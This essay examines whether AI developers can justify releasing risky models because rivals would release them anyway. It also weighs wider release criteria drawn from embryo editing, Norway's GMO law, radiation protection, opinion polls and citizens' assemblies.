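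Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examines the excuse in its title. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a fraction of the hunger, even if that fraction is too small for anyone to perceive.

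That solution works for many small harms that build up, such as fake reviews written by many different models. It fits the five developers less well, because any one release would do all the damage. Glover didn't reject every such excuse. He thought a refusal that really would change nothing, even by influencing other people, might do little more than keep one's own hands clean.

### Which views can accept the argument

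Anyone who judges a release by its net benefit has to accept the argument when the facts support it. The relevant facts include whether the release makes rivals hurry and whether holding back would make it easier for rivals to hold back too.

People who think a release requires the consent of those it puts at risk can't easily accept the excuse that somebody else would have exposed them to that risk anyway. A burglar can't excuse himself by proving that another burglar was on the way. But if a rival has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model, a further release may expose people to no new risk, which leaves them little to consent to.

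Scanlon's contractualism handles the case of the five developers particularly well because it tests general principles instead of single acts. If a principle let developers release a dangerous model whenever a rival would probably release one, all five could go ahead. The people who suffered the 100 units of harm could reasonably reject that principle. They would have less reason to reject a narrower one that let developers release a safer model once a more dangerous one was on the market.

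A developer that needs the public's permission to release a system still needs it after a competitor releases one without permission. A legislature could permit riskier releases for fear of falling behind another country, but then the public's representatives would have made that judgement instead of the company.

Those who want to hold the developer responsible need a way to stop each company from blaming the others. American courts faced this problem with DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women. It caused cancer in some of their daughters, who often couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let them sue several manufacturers and made each liable according to its share of the market. Under a similar rule, five developers with equal market shares would each pay for a fifth of the harm.

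For someone who thinks safety tests and existing law are enough to decide whether to release a model, the argument that a rival has released one matters only when the model fails the tests, since a model that passes needs no further justification. Even then, the argument can support release only if the company's safety standard makes an exception for what rivals do.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

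Even developers with good intentions can release too much if each decides alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose five developers each have a version of a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 percent.

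The developer that releases a model is likely to be the one that was most overoptimistic about it, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the lot's value. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence or ask themselves why nobody else has gone ahead. If that isn't enough, they suggest deferring to the group, for example by following a majority.

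The next table shows how much difference the rule makes if each developer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

| Rule for five developers | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a safe model is held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic developer then decides for everyone. Majority rule is much better at avoiding both bad releases and mistaken decisions to withhold, but only if the developers' errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If all five relied on the same faulty test, the chance of a bad release would be 10 percent under any of the rules.

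These figures also cast doubt on the 90 percent chance in the earlier example. If rivals released only by mistake, the chance that at least one of the other four would release would be 34 percent, and the developer would have to count 66 units of harm instead of 10. The chance reaches 90 percent only if rivals have another reason to release, such as a belief that everyone else will, so the prediction may be accurate mainly because the companies believe it.

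Something like the unilateralist's curse happened in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. That August, two computer science graduates published their own copy, even though OpenAI and Leahy had both held back. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the caution may have been unnecessary.

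### What a lead of a few months is worth

A rival's release usually comes later, and the delay can greatly reduce the harm it does. Suppose the developer withholds its model from the public but lets defenders use it privately, and in six months they fix 60 percent of the flaws it finds. A rival's release at that point would do 40 units of harm instead of 100. If that release has a 90 percent chance of happening, the expected harm from withholding the model is 36 units, so releasing it today adds 64 units. It would add only about 10 if the rival were a week behind, because defenders would have little time to fix flaws.

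Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, most of which have open weights, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger, especially if China had to advance the frontier instead of following.

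All of these estimates suggest that holding back gains some time, though less against an American rival than a Chinese one. But the estimates compare models' general abilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model that can find software flaws needs to know when a rival will match that ability and how good the rival's safeguards will be. Developers could judge this much better if every leading model were regularly tested for the same dangerous abilities. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the commercial sensitivity. That would help others judge its overall lead, but not its lead in hacking.

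### Safety policies with exceptions for rivals

Companies have written the argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk.

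In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. While OpenAI's exception depended on a rival's actions, which outsiders could check, Anthropic's depends on how close its rivals are, and by Amodei's account American companies are nearly always close. Unless a lead of a few months counts as significant, Anthropic may hardly ever have to pause.

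A company has a reasonable case for some exception to a promise to stop, because stopping whatever happens could leave the most reckless developer in front and the careful one unable to influence it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company work out how fast it can safely improve its models and promise not to go faster, unless it would fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Under that wording, the company would need evidence about its rival, not just a suspicion. Someone other than the company should judge that evidence.

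In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to letting a race set the standard at all. They point out that during the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limits on the risk from nuclear power. His upper limit was about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now cite competition with China to justify making that decision themselves.

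The comparison with power stations is fair for commercial AI products, since a worse Soviet power station did not make one in Ohio any safer. It is less helpful if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the others, because a rival's progress would then be a danger. That danger would give a government a reason to relax a limit, but it would not entitle a company to do so on its own authority.

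### Proposals to slow down together

If each company would hold back as long as the others did, the obvious solution is an agreement. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, which is more modest than asking for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms.

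That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. The other proposals needed cooperation from others, and some needed government help because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) mentions the same obstacle to Altman's hope that other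 companies would slow down alongside OpenAI.

Altman supported Amodei's proposal, but others did not. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can sometimes hold back without an agreement, but not that every company will. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. If both governments see AI as a contest that one of them must win, a company's promise to slow down won't reassure either of them.

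By the end of November, both leading companies were asking for binding or shared rules. Amodei called for a federal law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that each leading developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that, on the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to less cautious ones. OpenAI also complained that it made major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

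An agreement would solve that problem only if each side could check that the others were keeping it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, have drafted one led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors could find hidden chips by tracing sales and electricity use, and with the help of whistleblowers. The plan is unusually specific, but some models that are already public were trained with more computing power than it would allow, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

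Their plan is about development, which a company can hide. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement to withhold them would be much easier to verify, because anyone can see whether a rival's model is on sale, and it would reduce misuse by customers. However, a company could still use its best model internally to build a better one, so its rivals might suspect that it was getting ahead while appearing to wait.

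### Whether rivals follow

The evidence about whether restraint spreads is mixed. When Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thinks job applicants help good practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators access to everything employees can see, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

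A refusal to sell can also create an opening for rivals. After Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement it had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist the pressure too. The case supports the prediction that someone else will step in, but it also shows that a refusal can strengthen a rival's employees who want their company to refuse.

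Holding back a model weakens a developer's competitive position even when others do something similar. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from general release between February and June. OpenAI said its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". These statements are evidence that companies sometimes accept a loss without a guarantee that their rivals will share it, but both companies have an interest in appearing responsible, and outsiders can't easily measure what they lost.

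Anthropic's latest delay is even harder to check. In November it put off the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The pause was also partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

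Evaluators with full access could confirm the dates of such a delay and whether rivals used the time to catch up or to improve their safeguards. If companies also stated in advance how they would respond to a delay by competitors, people could compare those statements with what happened. At present, a developer that says its rivals would release anyway is usually guessing, and those rivals are making the same guess about it.

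## Whether wider criteria work in practice

A developer worried about its rivals will want to know how long any condition beyond safety would delay a release, and whether the condition could ever be met. Other fields offer some evidence. Scientists have demanded public agreement before anyone edits the genes of future children. Norway weighs ethics and social benefit when companies want to sell genetically modified organisms. Under radiation law, regulators consider whether a new use of radiation does more good than harm.

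### "Broad societal consensus" on editing embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on to her own children. In December 2015, the organisers of the International Summit on Human Gene Editing said that any clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Beyond the risks to the patient, the organisers worried that a change would be hard to remove once it had spread through the population, that it would cross borders, and that rich families might buy advantages for their children.

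They didn't say whose agreement was needed, how much was enough, or who would decide when it had been reached. They also had no power to enforce the condition and acknowledged that each country makes its own laws.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. The National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) recounts that the Chinese authorities found he and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents and misled doctors into implanting the embryos. He and his collaborators received fines and prison sentences. The demands for consensus and safety and the ordinary rules of research all failed to stop him, so his case is better evidence against relying on unenforced statements than against asking for consensus.

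Many of He's critics accused him of ignoring an international consensus, but they meant different things by this, according to an essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Some meant a political consensus, which leaned towards a ban, and others meant agreement among scientists. Only a few meant the broad societal consensus that the summit had asked for. One kind of consensus can exist without another. Scientists might one day agree that editing out a fatal disease was safe while most of the public still opposed it, or patients might want it while the law forbade it.

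The academies responded to the births by setting up an international commission to work out how to move the technique from the laboratory to the clinic. The commission thought public discussion was as important as the clinical evidence, and no country should go ahead without that discussion. But its instructions limited it to scientific and clinical questions, so it left open how a country should hold the discussion or judge the result. The bioethicist Jackie Leach Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, agreed with critics who called this division between science and ethics artificial. She still thought the separation was a step in the right direction, because the ethical questions needed more than a couple of chapters at the end of a scientific report.

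At the third international summit on human genome editing, in London in 2023, the organisers dropped the requirement for broad societal consensus and asked for reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight. Legal approval is a much clearer condition than consensus, because anyone can check whether a country's law allows a treatment. It is also weaker, since a legislature can approve something that many people oppose.

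Britain had already shown how a legislature could make such a decision. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and may pass on serious diseases. Doctors can combine the parents' main DNA with a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, so the child inherits DNA from all three. The British fertility regulator consulted the public in 2012, and the House of Commons approved the technique in 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The regulator licenses clinics and considers each case separately, and only parents at risk of passing on a serious disease can apply. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

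A quarter of the MPs who voted were against, so there was no strict consensus, but Parliament had a definite question and the authority to answer it. The same regulator judges which inherited conditions are serious enough to justify testing embryos. Although "serious" is vague, the regulator had approved testing for more than 600 conditions by 2020, according to the National Academies and the Royal Society.

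### Social benefit and ethics in Norwegian law

Norway's *Gene Technology Act* (1993) requires people to produce and use genetically modified organisms in an ethically justifiable way. The authorities may approve a release only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give "considerable weight" to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development. They must consult the public on applications, and they take advice from the Norwegian Environment Agency and a Biotechnology Advisory Board. A product that the European Union has approved under its main directive on releases is legal in Norway unless the government bans it.

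In 2017 Norway banned maize 1507, which the EU had approved for animal feed and industrial use. The Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition* (2017) accepts that importing the maize would not increase the risk to health or the environment in Norway, and the Environment Agency had advised against a ban. But the maize tolerates glufosinate-ammonium, so farmers abroad could spray it with this weedkiller, which Norway had withdrawn in 2008 because of its harmful effects. Many Norwegians objected to importing maize grown this way, partly out of solidarity with farmers in developing countries. The ministry thought the ethical objections were enough on their own to justify the ban.

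No test of the maize's safety for Norwegians could have settled that objection. Similarly, someone might object to an AI model because of how its developer treated the people who labelled its training data, even if the model was completely safe.

The ban was easy to impose, though, because the ministry knew of no Norwegian farmer, feed company or consumer who wanted the maize. It is therefore weak evidence of what the government would do if a product raised ethical objections but also brought large benefits. The ministry did not object to five lines of genetically modified carnation that it considered at the same time.

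Ten of the advisory board's fifteen members now want to abolish the criteria the board helped to apply, according to Bioteknologirådet's *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026). They complain that the criteria make decisions unpredictable, discourage research and can count only against a product. Norway can use them to ban a product the EU has approved, but can hardly ever use them to approve one the EU has rejected. The authorities have never used them to tip a decision in favour of an application, and the maize is the only product they have banned on these criteria alone. The board also finds that applicants rarely supply enough information for it to judge a product's social benefits, partly because the official questions are so general.

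The other five members want to keep the criteria. They think the criteria give the public some democratic control over gene technology, maintain consumers' trust, and protect a country with little farmland and vulnerable ecosystems. Even the majority doesn't want to judge everything by safety alone. It points out that a European directive from 2015 would still let Norway ban a crop from being grown on its territory for reasons other than risk.

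Few genetically modified products reach Norway, but the need for a separate Norwegian application and the public's dislike of such food probably explain this more than the criteria do. Under the Act, the authorities have approved only carnations for sale, while the EU had approved 89 genetically modified products for food and feed by February 2026. The criteria don't apply to processed products such as oil, yet Norway has approved only one of those, in 2023, and as far as the board knows, no feed company has used it.

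Norway has recently narrowed the criteria. In May 2025, parliament passed an amendment (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 63*, 2025) that lets the authorities approve field trials without considering ethics, social benefit or sustainability, and requires them to leave these out when they assess trials of human medicines. The change took effect that October. In March 2026, the Environment Agency approved a field trial of a blight-resistant potato, the first of any genetically modified organism since the Act came into force 33 years earlier. The timing suggests that the old requirement had discouraged research, though a single approval is weak evidence.

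Both sides welcomed parts of the reform. Tage Thorstensen, who develops gene-edited lettuce, says in NIBIO's *EU clears the way for CRISPR crops* that the reform has made field trials somewhat easier. The previous August, the Environment Agency had refused to let his team take chopped lettuce to a political festival. GMWatch's *Norway's Parliament revises GMO law, retains precautionary stance* (2025) reports that a Norwegian campaign group was also largely pleased, because risk assessment and labelling remain compulsory. The criteria will probably soon apply to fewer plants. Växtnoden's *Nyhetsbrev nr 3-2026* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has backed rules that exempt plants with small genetic changes from the EU's law on genetically modified organisms. The advisory board expects Norway to follow.

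### Net benefit before dose limits

In radiation protection, a practice must meet a wider criterion, called justification, before regulators consider whether doses are as low as reasonably achievable and below the legal limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations form the basis of most national radiation protection laws, stated the principle in 2007: "Any decision that alters the radiation exposure situation should do more good than harm."

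A product can therefore be unacceptable even if it exposes people to very little radiation. International standards rule out adding radioactive material to toys and jewellery, because the benefit is frivolous, but many countries allow smoke alarms that contain a speck of radioactive americium, because the alarms save lives.

The principle requires a net benefit, but regulators don't have to show that the practice is better than every alternative. The commission thinks that is usually beyond their responsibility. So a government could find nuclear power justified without first proving that wind power would be worse.

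In Britain, ministers decide whether each new class of practice is justified, and regulators then license individual sites or machines. Practices that existed before May 2000 count as justified unless important new evidence casts doubt on them.

In 2008 the nuclear industry's trade association asked ministers to approve new types of reactor. In October 2010 the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, decided that two designs were justified because the country would gain a secure supply of low-carbon electricity and the harm to health would be small. Parliament agreed. Critics had wanted a public inquiry first, but Huhne refused. The previous government had already decided to support new reactors, so rejecting the designs would have been surprising.

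A factory at Sellafield shows how a net-benefit test can fail. A state-owned company built it in the 1990s to make reactor fuel from plutonium, at a cost of about £470 million, before ministers had decided whether running it was justified. When ministers approved it in 2001, they ignored the construction costs because the money had already been spent. On that basis, consultants estimated a net benefit of a little over £200 million. Including the construction costs would have turned that into a loss of about £250 million.

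Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace challenged the decision, and the Court of Appeal sided with the ministers. Ignoring money that can't be recovered is sensible when deciding whether to open a finished factory, but it means a company can make a bad project look justified by building it first. The factory closed in 2011 after making only a small fraction of the fuel it was designed to produce.

An AI developer is in the same position when it has spent $1 billion training a model and then asks whether to release it. The training costs no longer count, so even a small benefit may seem to justify release. A developer that took net benefit seriously would make a first estimate of it before training, when it could still save the money.

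### What people tell pollsters about AI

These criteria all depend to some extent on what the public will accept. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or delayed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

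According to Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster contacted people by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October, then weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

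The 64 percent includes the 30 percent of respondents who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The remaining 34 percent or so would accept it once developers had shown they could control it, so they might support development if the safety problem were solved, but the first group still would not.

Most of the other 36 percent had an opinion. The pollster put 16 percent of respondents in a group who were content with development under current conditions, either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16 percent somewhere in between. Comparing 64 percent with 16 is fairer than comparing it with 5, and still shows a large majority for caution. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't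 want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, even people who were happy with normal business processes or had no opinion.

Some of the answers also seem to conflict. About 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and roughly as many wanted AI regulated like medicines. But regulating it like software came third, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64 percent supported. At least a third of respondents must therefore have supported regulating AI both like medicines and like software, although software needs no approval before sale. People often agree with proposals that sound responsible when a pollster offers them one at a time, so the poll is better evidence that Americans want more regulation than of which kind they want.

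Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI have found similar but less dramatic results. The institute cites an April 2025 poll by Quinnipiac University in which 69 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 44 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, against 38 percent who expected the opposite. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a July 2026 survey funded by the university and research foundations, found that American adults had mixed views about AI's implications. Those mixed views are compatible with the institute's result, because someone can like today's chatbots and still fear a machine that outperforms everybody.

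None of these polls asked whether a particular company should release a particular model. A politician could reasonably cite them to support a law on advanced AI, but a developer couldn't use them to show that the public had approved or rejected its next release.

### What people conclude when they deliberate

A poll records what people think before they have heard much about a subject. In a deliberative exercise, participants hear evidence and discuss it, or at least respond to each other's proposals, before giving their views. AI companies have run several of these exercises, and public bodies have run others.

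| Exercise | Participants | Method | Main finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed rules for a chatbot online and voted on each other's | About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules | Anthropic trained an experimental model on them, and later added a principle about disability rights to Claude's rules |
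| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Read a briefing, talked in small groups and questioned experts | Most accepted chatbots that use past conversations, provided that users know | Advisory |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | Judged a model's possible answers to difficult requests | Participants mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules | OpenAI changed some of its rules and declined to change others |
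| Two British citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 people | Heard evidence for five days | Accuracy matters more than explanations in medicine, but less in hiring and criminal justice | The data protection regulator used the findings in its guidance |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Met over three weekends | Recommendations for European AI policy | Advisory |

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed something as a result of the company exercises. But the companies chose the questions, which were about how a chatbot should behave. None of the five exercises included the question of whether anyone should release a model at all. A company gives up much less by adding a principle about disability rights than by accepting that it may not sell its product.

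The British juries show what deliberation can add to a poll. Most people would probably tell a pollster that AI systems should explain their decisions. The jurors had to choose between a system that explained its decisions and a more accurate one that didn't. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes, where a mistake could kill the patient, but wanted explanations when a system sifted job applications, so that a rejected candidate could challenge the result. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their reasons are useful to anyone writing the rules.

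How much an assembly achieves depends largely on what the government has promised to do with its conclusions. In Ireland in 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee considered their report, and in 2018 the public voted for the change by 66 percent to 34. In France, President Macron told a convention of 150 citizens on climate policy that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. A government could do the same to an AI assembly's proposals if they were expensive and nobody had agreed beforehand to put them to a vote.

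### Whether the criteria become a disguised veto

People who oppose a technology outright may support a condition because they expect nobody to meet it. "Broad societal consensus" could be such a condition. No one has the authority to declare that it exists, so an opponent can always say that society hasn't agreed yet.

Norway's criteria come close to a veto for a different reason. A good result can hardly help an applicant. In one opinion, the board, then called Bioteknologinemnda, advised the government by 15 votes to four to refuse 27 applications for maize. The majority argued that such crops make weeds resistant to weedkillers sooner and may harm insects that aren't pests. These reasons may apply equally to all the varieties. But a board that can reject 27 products together is judging a type of farming, so a company can do little to improve its application.

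It also matters whether a product must satisfy each criterion separately. If a worthwhile product has an 80 percent chance of satisfying each of three criteria, and the three judgements are independent, it has only a 51 percent chance of satisfying them all. If the authorities instead make one overall judgement, a large social benefit can make up for a small ethical doubt. In the Norwegian government's *NOU 2023* (2023), a public committee unanimously recommended a single overall judgement, and nine of the board's fifteen members agreed in 2026. The other six feared that one consideration would then overshadow the rest. Their fear is reasonable if the product might seriously wrong someone, since a big enough profit could outweigh almost anything in an overall judgement.

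British regulators and ministers have applied value-laden criteria and still approved mitochondrial replacement, hundreds of embryo tests and two nuclear reactors. In each case, someone had the authority to approve the application, and its benefits counted in its favour. A similar condition on AI releases would need both features to avoid becoming a ban.

### Whether the criteria are too slow

Norway banned the maize in 2017, 14 years after the Environment Agency opened its consultation and 12 years after the EU approved it. The ethical assessment was not the only cause of the delay. According to Det Norske Videnskaps-Akademi (2023), there was disagreement until 2017 about how Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein should treat organisms that the EU had already assessed. The delay probably did little damage, since nobody in Norway seemed to want the maize.

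Other decisions were quicker. British ministers took a little over two years to decide that the reactors were justified, and Ireland held its referendum about a year after its assembly voted. Those times are reasonable for a power station or a constitution but would be far too long for an AI model, which may be out of date by then.

Authorities could decide faster if they ruled on classes of releases in advance, as British ministers do with radiation. For example, a legislature could ask an assembly whether developers may publish the weights of any model that can break into well-protected systems on its own. The assembly might take six months, but its answer would apply to every later model of that kind. A developer would then only have to show which class its model belonged to. The legislature could reopen the question if important new evidence appeared.

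Norway's reform suggests that applying the wider criteria only when a release becomes large could also save time. A researcher there can now plant a field of experimental potatoes after a safety assessment, but a company that wants to sell them must still satisfy the ethical criteria. A developer could give a model to fifty vetted testers after safety checks alone, then answer the wider questions before releasing it to the public. This would suit small trials better than large ones, because even a "limited" AI release can reach a million people.

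### Whether consultation approves decisions already made

An organisation that has already decided what to do may consult people so that it can claim their support. Approval can also mean little when it comes late. Ministers held several public consultations on the Sellafield factory, but the company had already built it, and the construction costs no longer counted against approving it.

Consultation doesn't always end in approval. The Norwegian government overruled its own Environment Agency on the maize, partly because of the objections it had received. This raises the opposite worry, that organised groups will capture the process. Trade unions, farmers' organisations and environmental groups opposed the maize, and large supermarket chains were working to keep genetically modified goods out of the country. Some of them may have had commercial as well as moral reasons. The ministry partly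 addressed this worry by also citing surveys of ordinary consumers, which found considerable scepticism about biotechnology in food.

In 2003 Britain held a national debate on genetically modified crops that anyone could join. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and most of them were strongly opposed. The organisers also brought together 77 people who had not sought out the debate. These people were less hostile and saw more possible benefits, although they became more doubtful as they learned more. An open consultation on AI would probably attract worried activists and enthusiastic customers, so its organisers would have to choose some participants at random to find out what the rest of the public thought.

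Industry can capture the process too, because it usually supplies the evidence. A trade association submitted the application for the British reactors, and an AI developer would know far more about its own model than any assembly would. Frazier's council would have the same problem. Independent experts could question the developer in front of the members, as lawyers question witnesses before a jury.

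One can usually tell in advance whether a consultation is serious. If a developer announces a launch date and then asks the public for comments, the comments can change only the details. A consultation is more convincing if the developer says beforehand which answers would make it delay the launch or restrict access, and if someone else writes the questions.

### Faster releases and countless uses

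AI's range of uses is probably harder to deal with than its speed, which is the more obvious difference from the other technologies. Norwegian applicants struggled to document the social benefits of a maize that companies would only feed to animals or process in factories. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to do the same for thousands of uses, including homework, medical advice, hacking and companionship, and customers will discover many of them only after the release.

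The wider criteria would be easier to apply to particular uses, such as companion chatbots for children or software that sifts job applications. They would also suit a few large decisions about general models, such as whether to publish the weights of one that could help someone design a virus. Requiring a full ethical assessment of every small update would create a lot of paperwork, and assessors would probably give each update very little thought.

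AI also has many more users than genetically modified maize has had in Norway. The government could ban the maize without taking away something people already used. If it blocked a popular model, students, programmers and hospitals would notice the same day, and many would look for a way round the ban. Norway's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a government could enforce ethical criteria against something people use every day.

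Some AI releases are easier to handle than edited embryos in that a developer can withdraw them. People have to agree on a change to a child's genes beforehand because nobody can reverse it. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, so a country could allow a limited release for six months while an assembly considered whether to let it continue. Switching the model off wouldn't undo an attack that someone had carried out in the meantime. A trial release also wouldn't work for published weights, which can't be recalled, so the assembly would have to decide before they were published.
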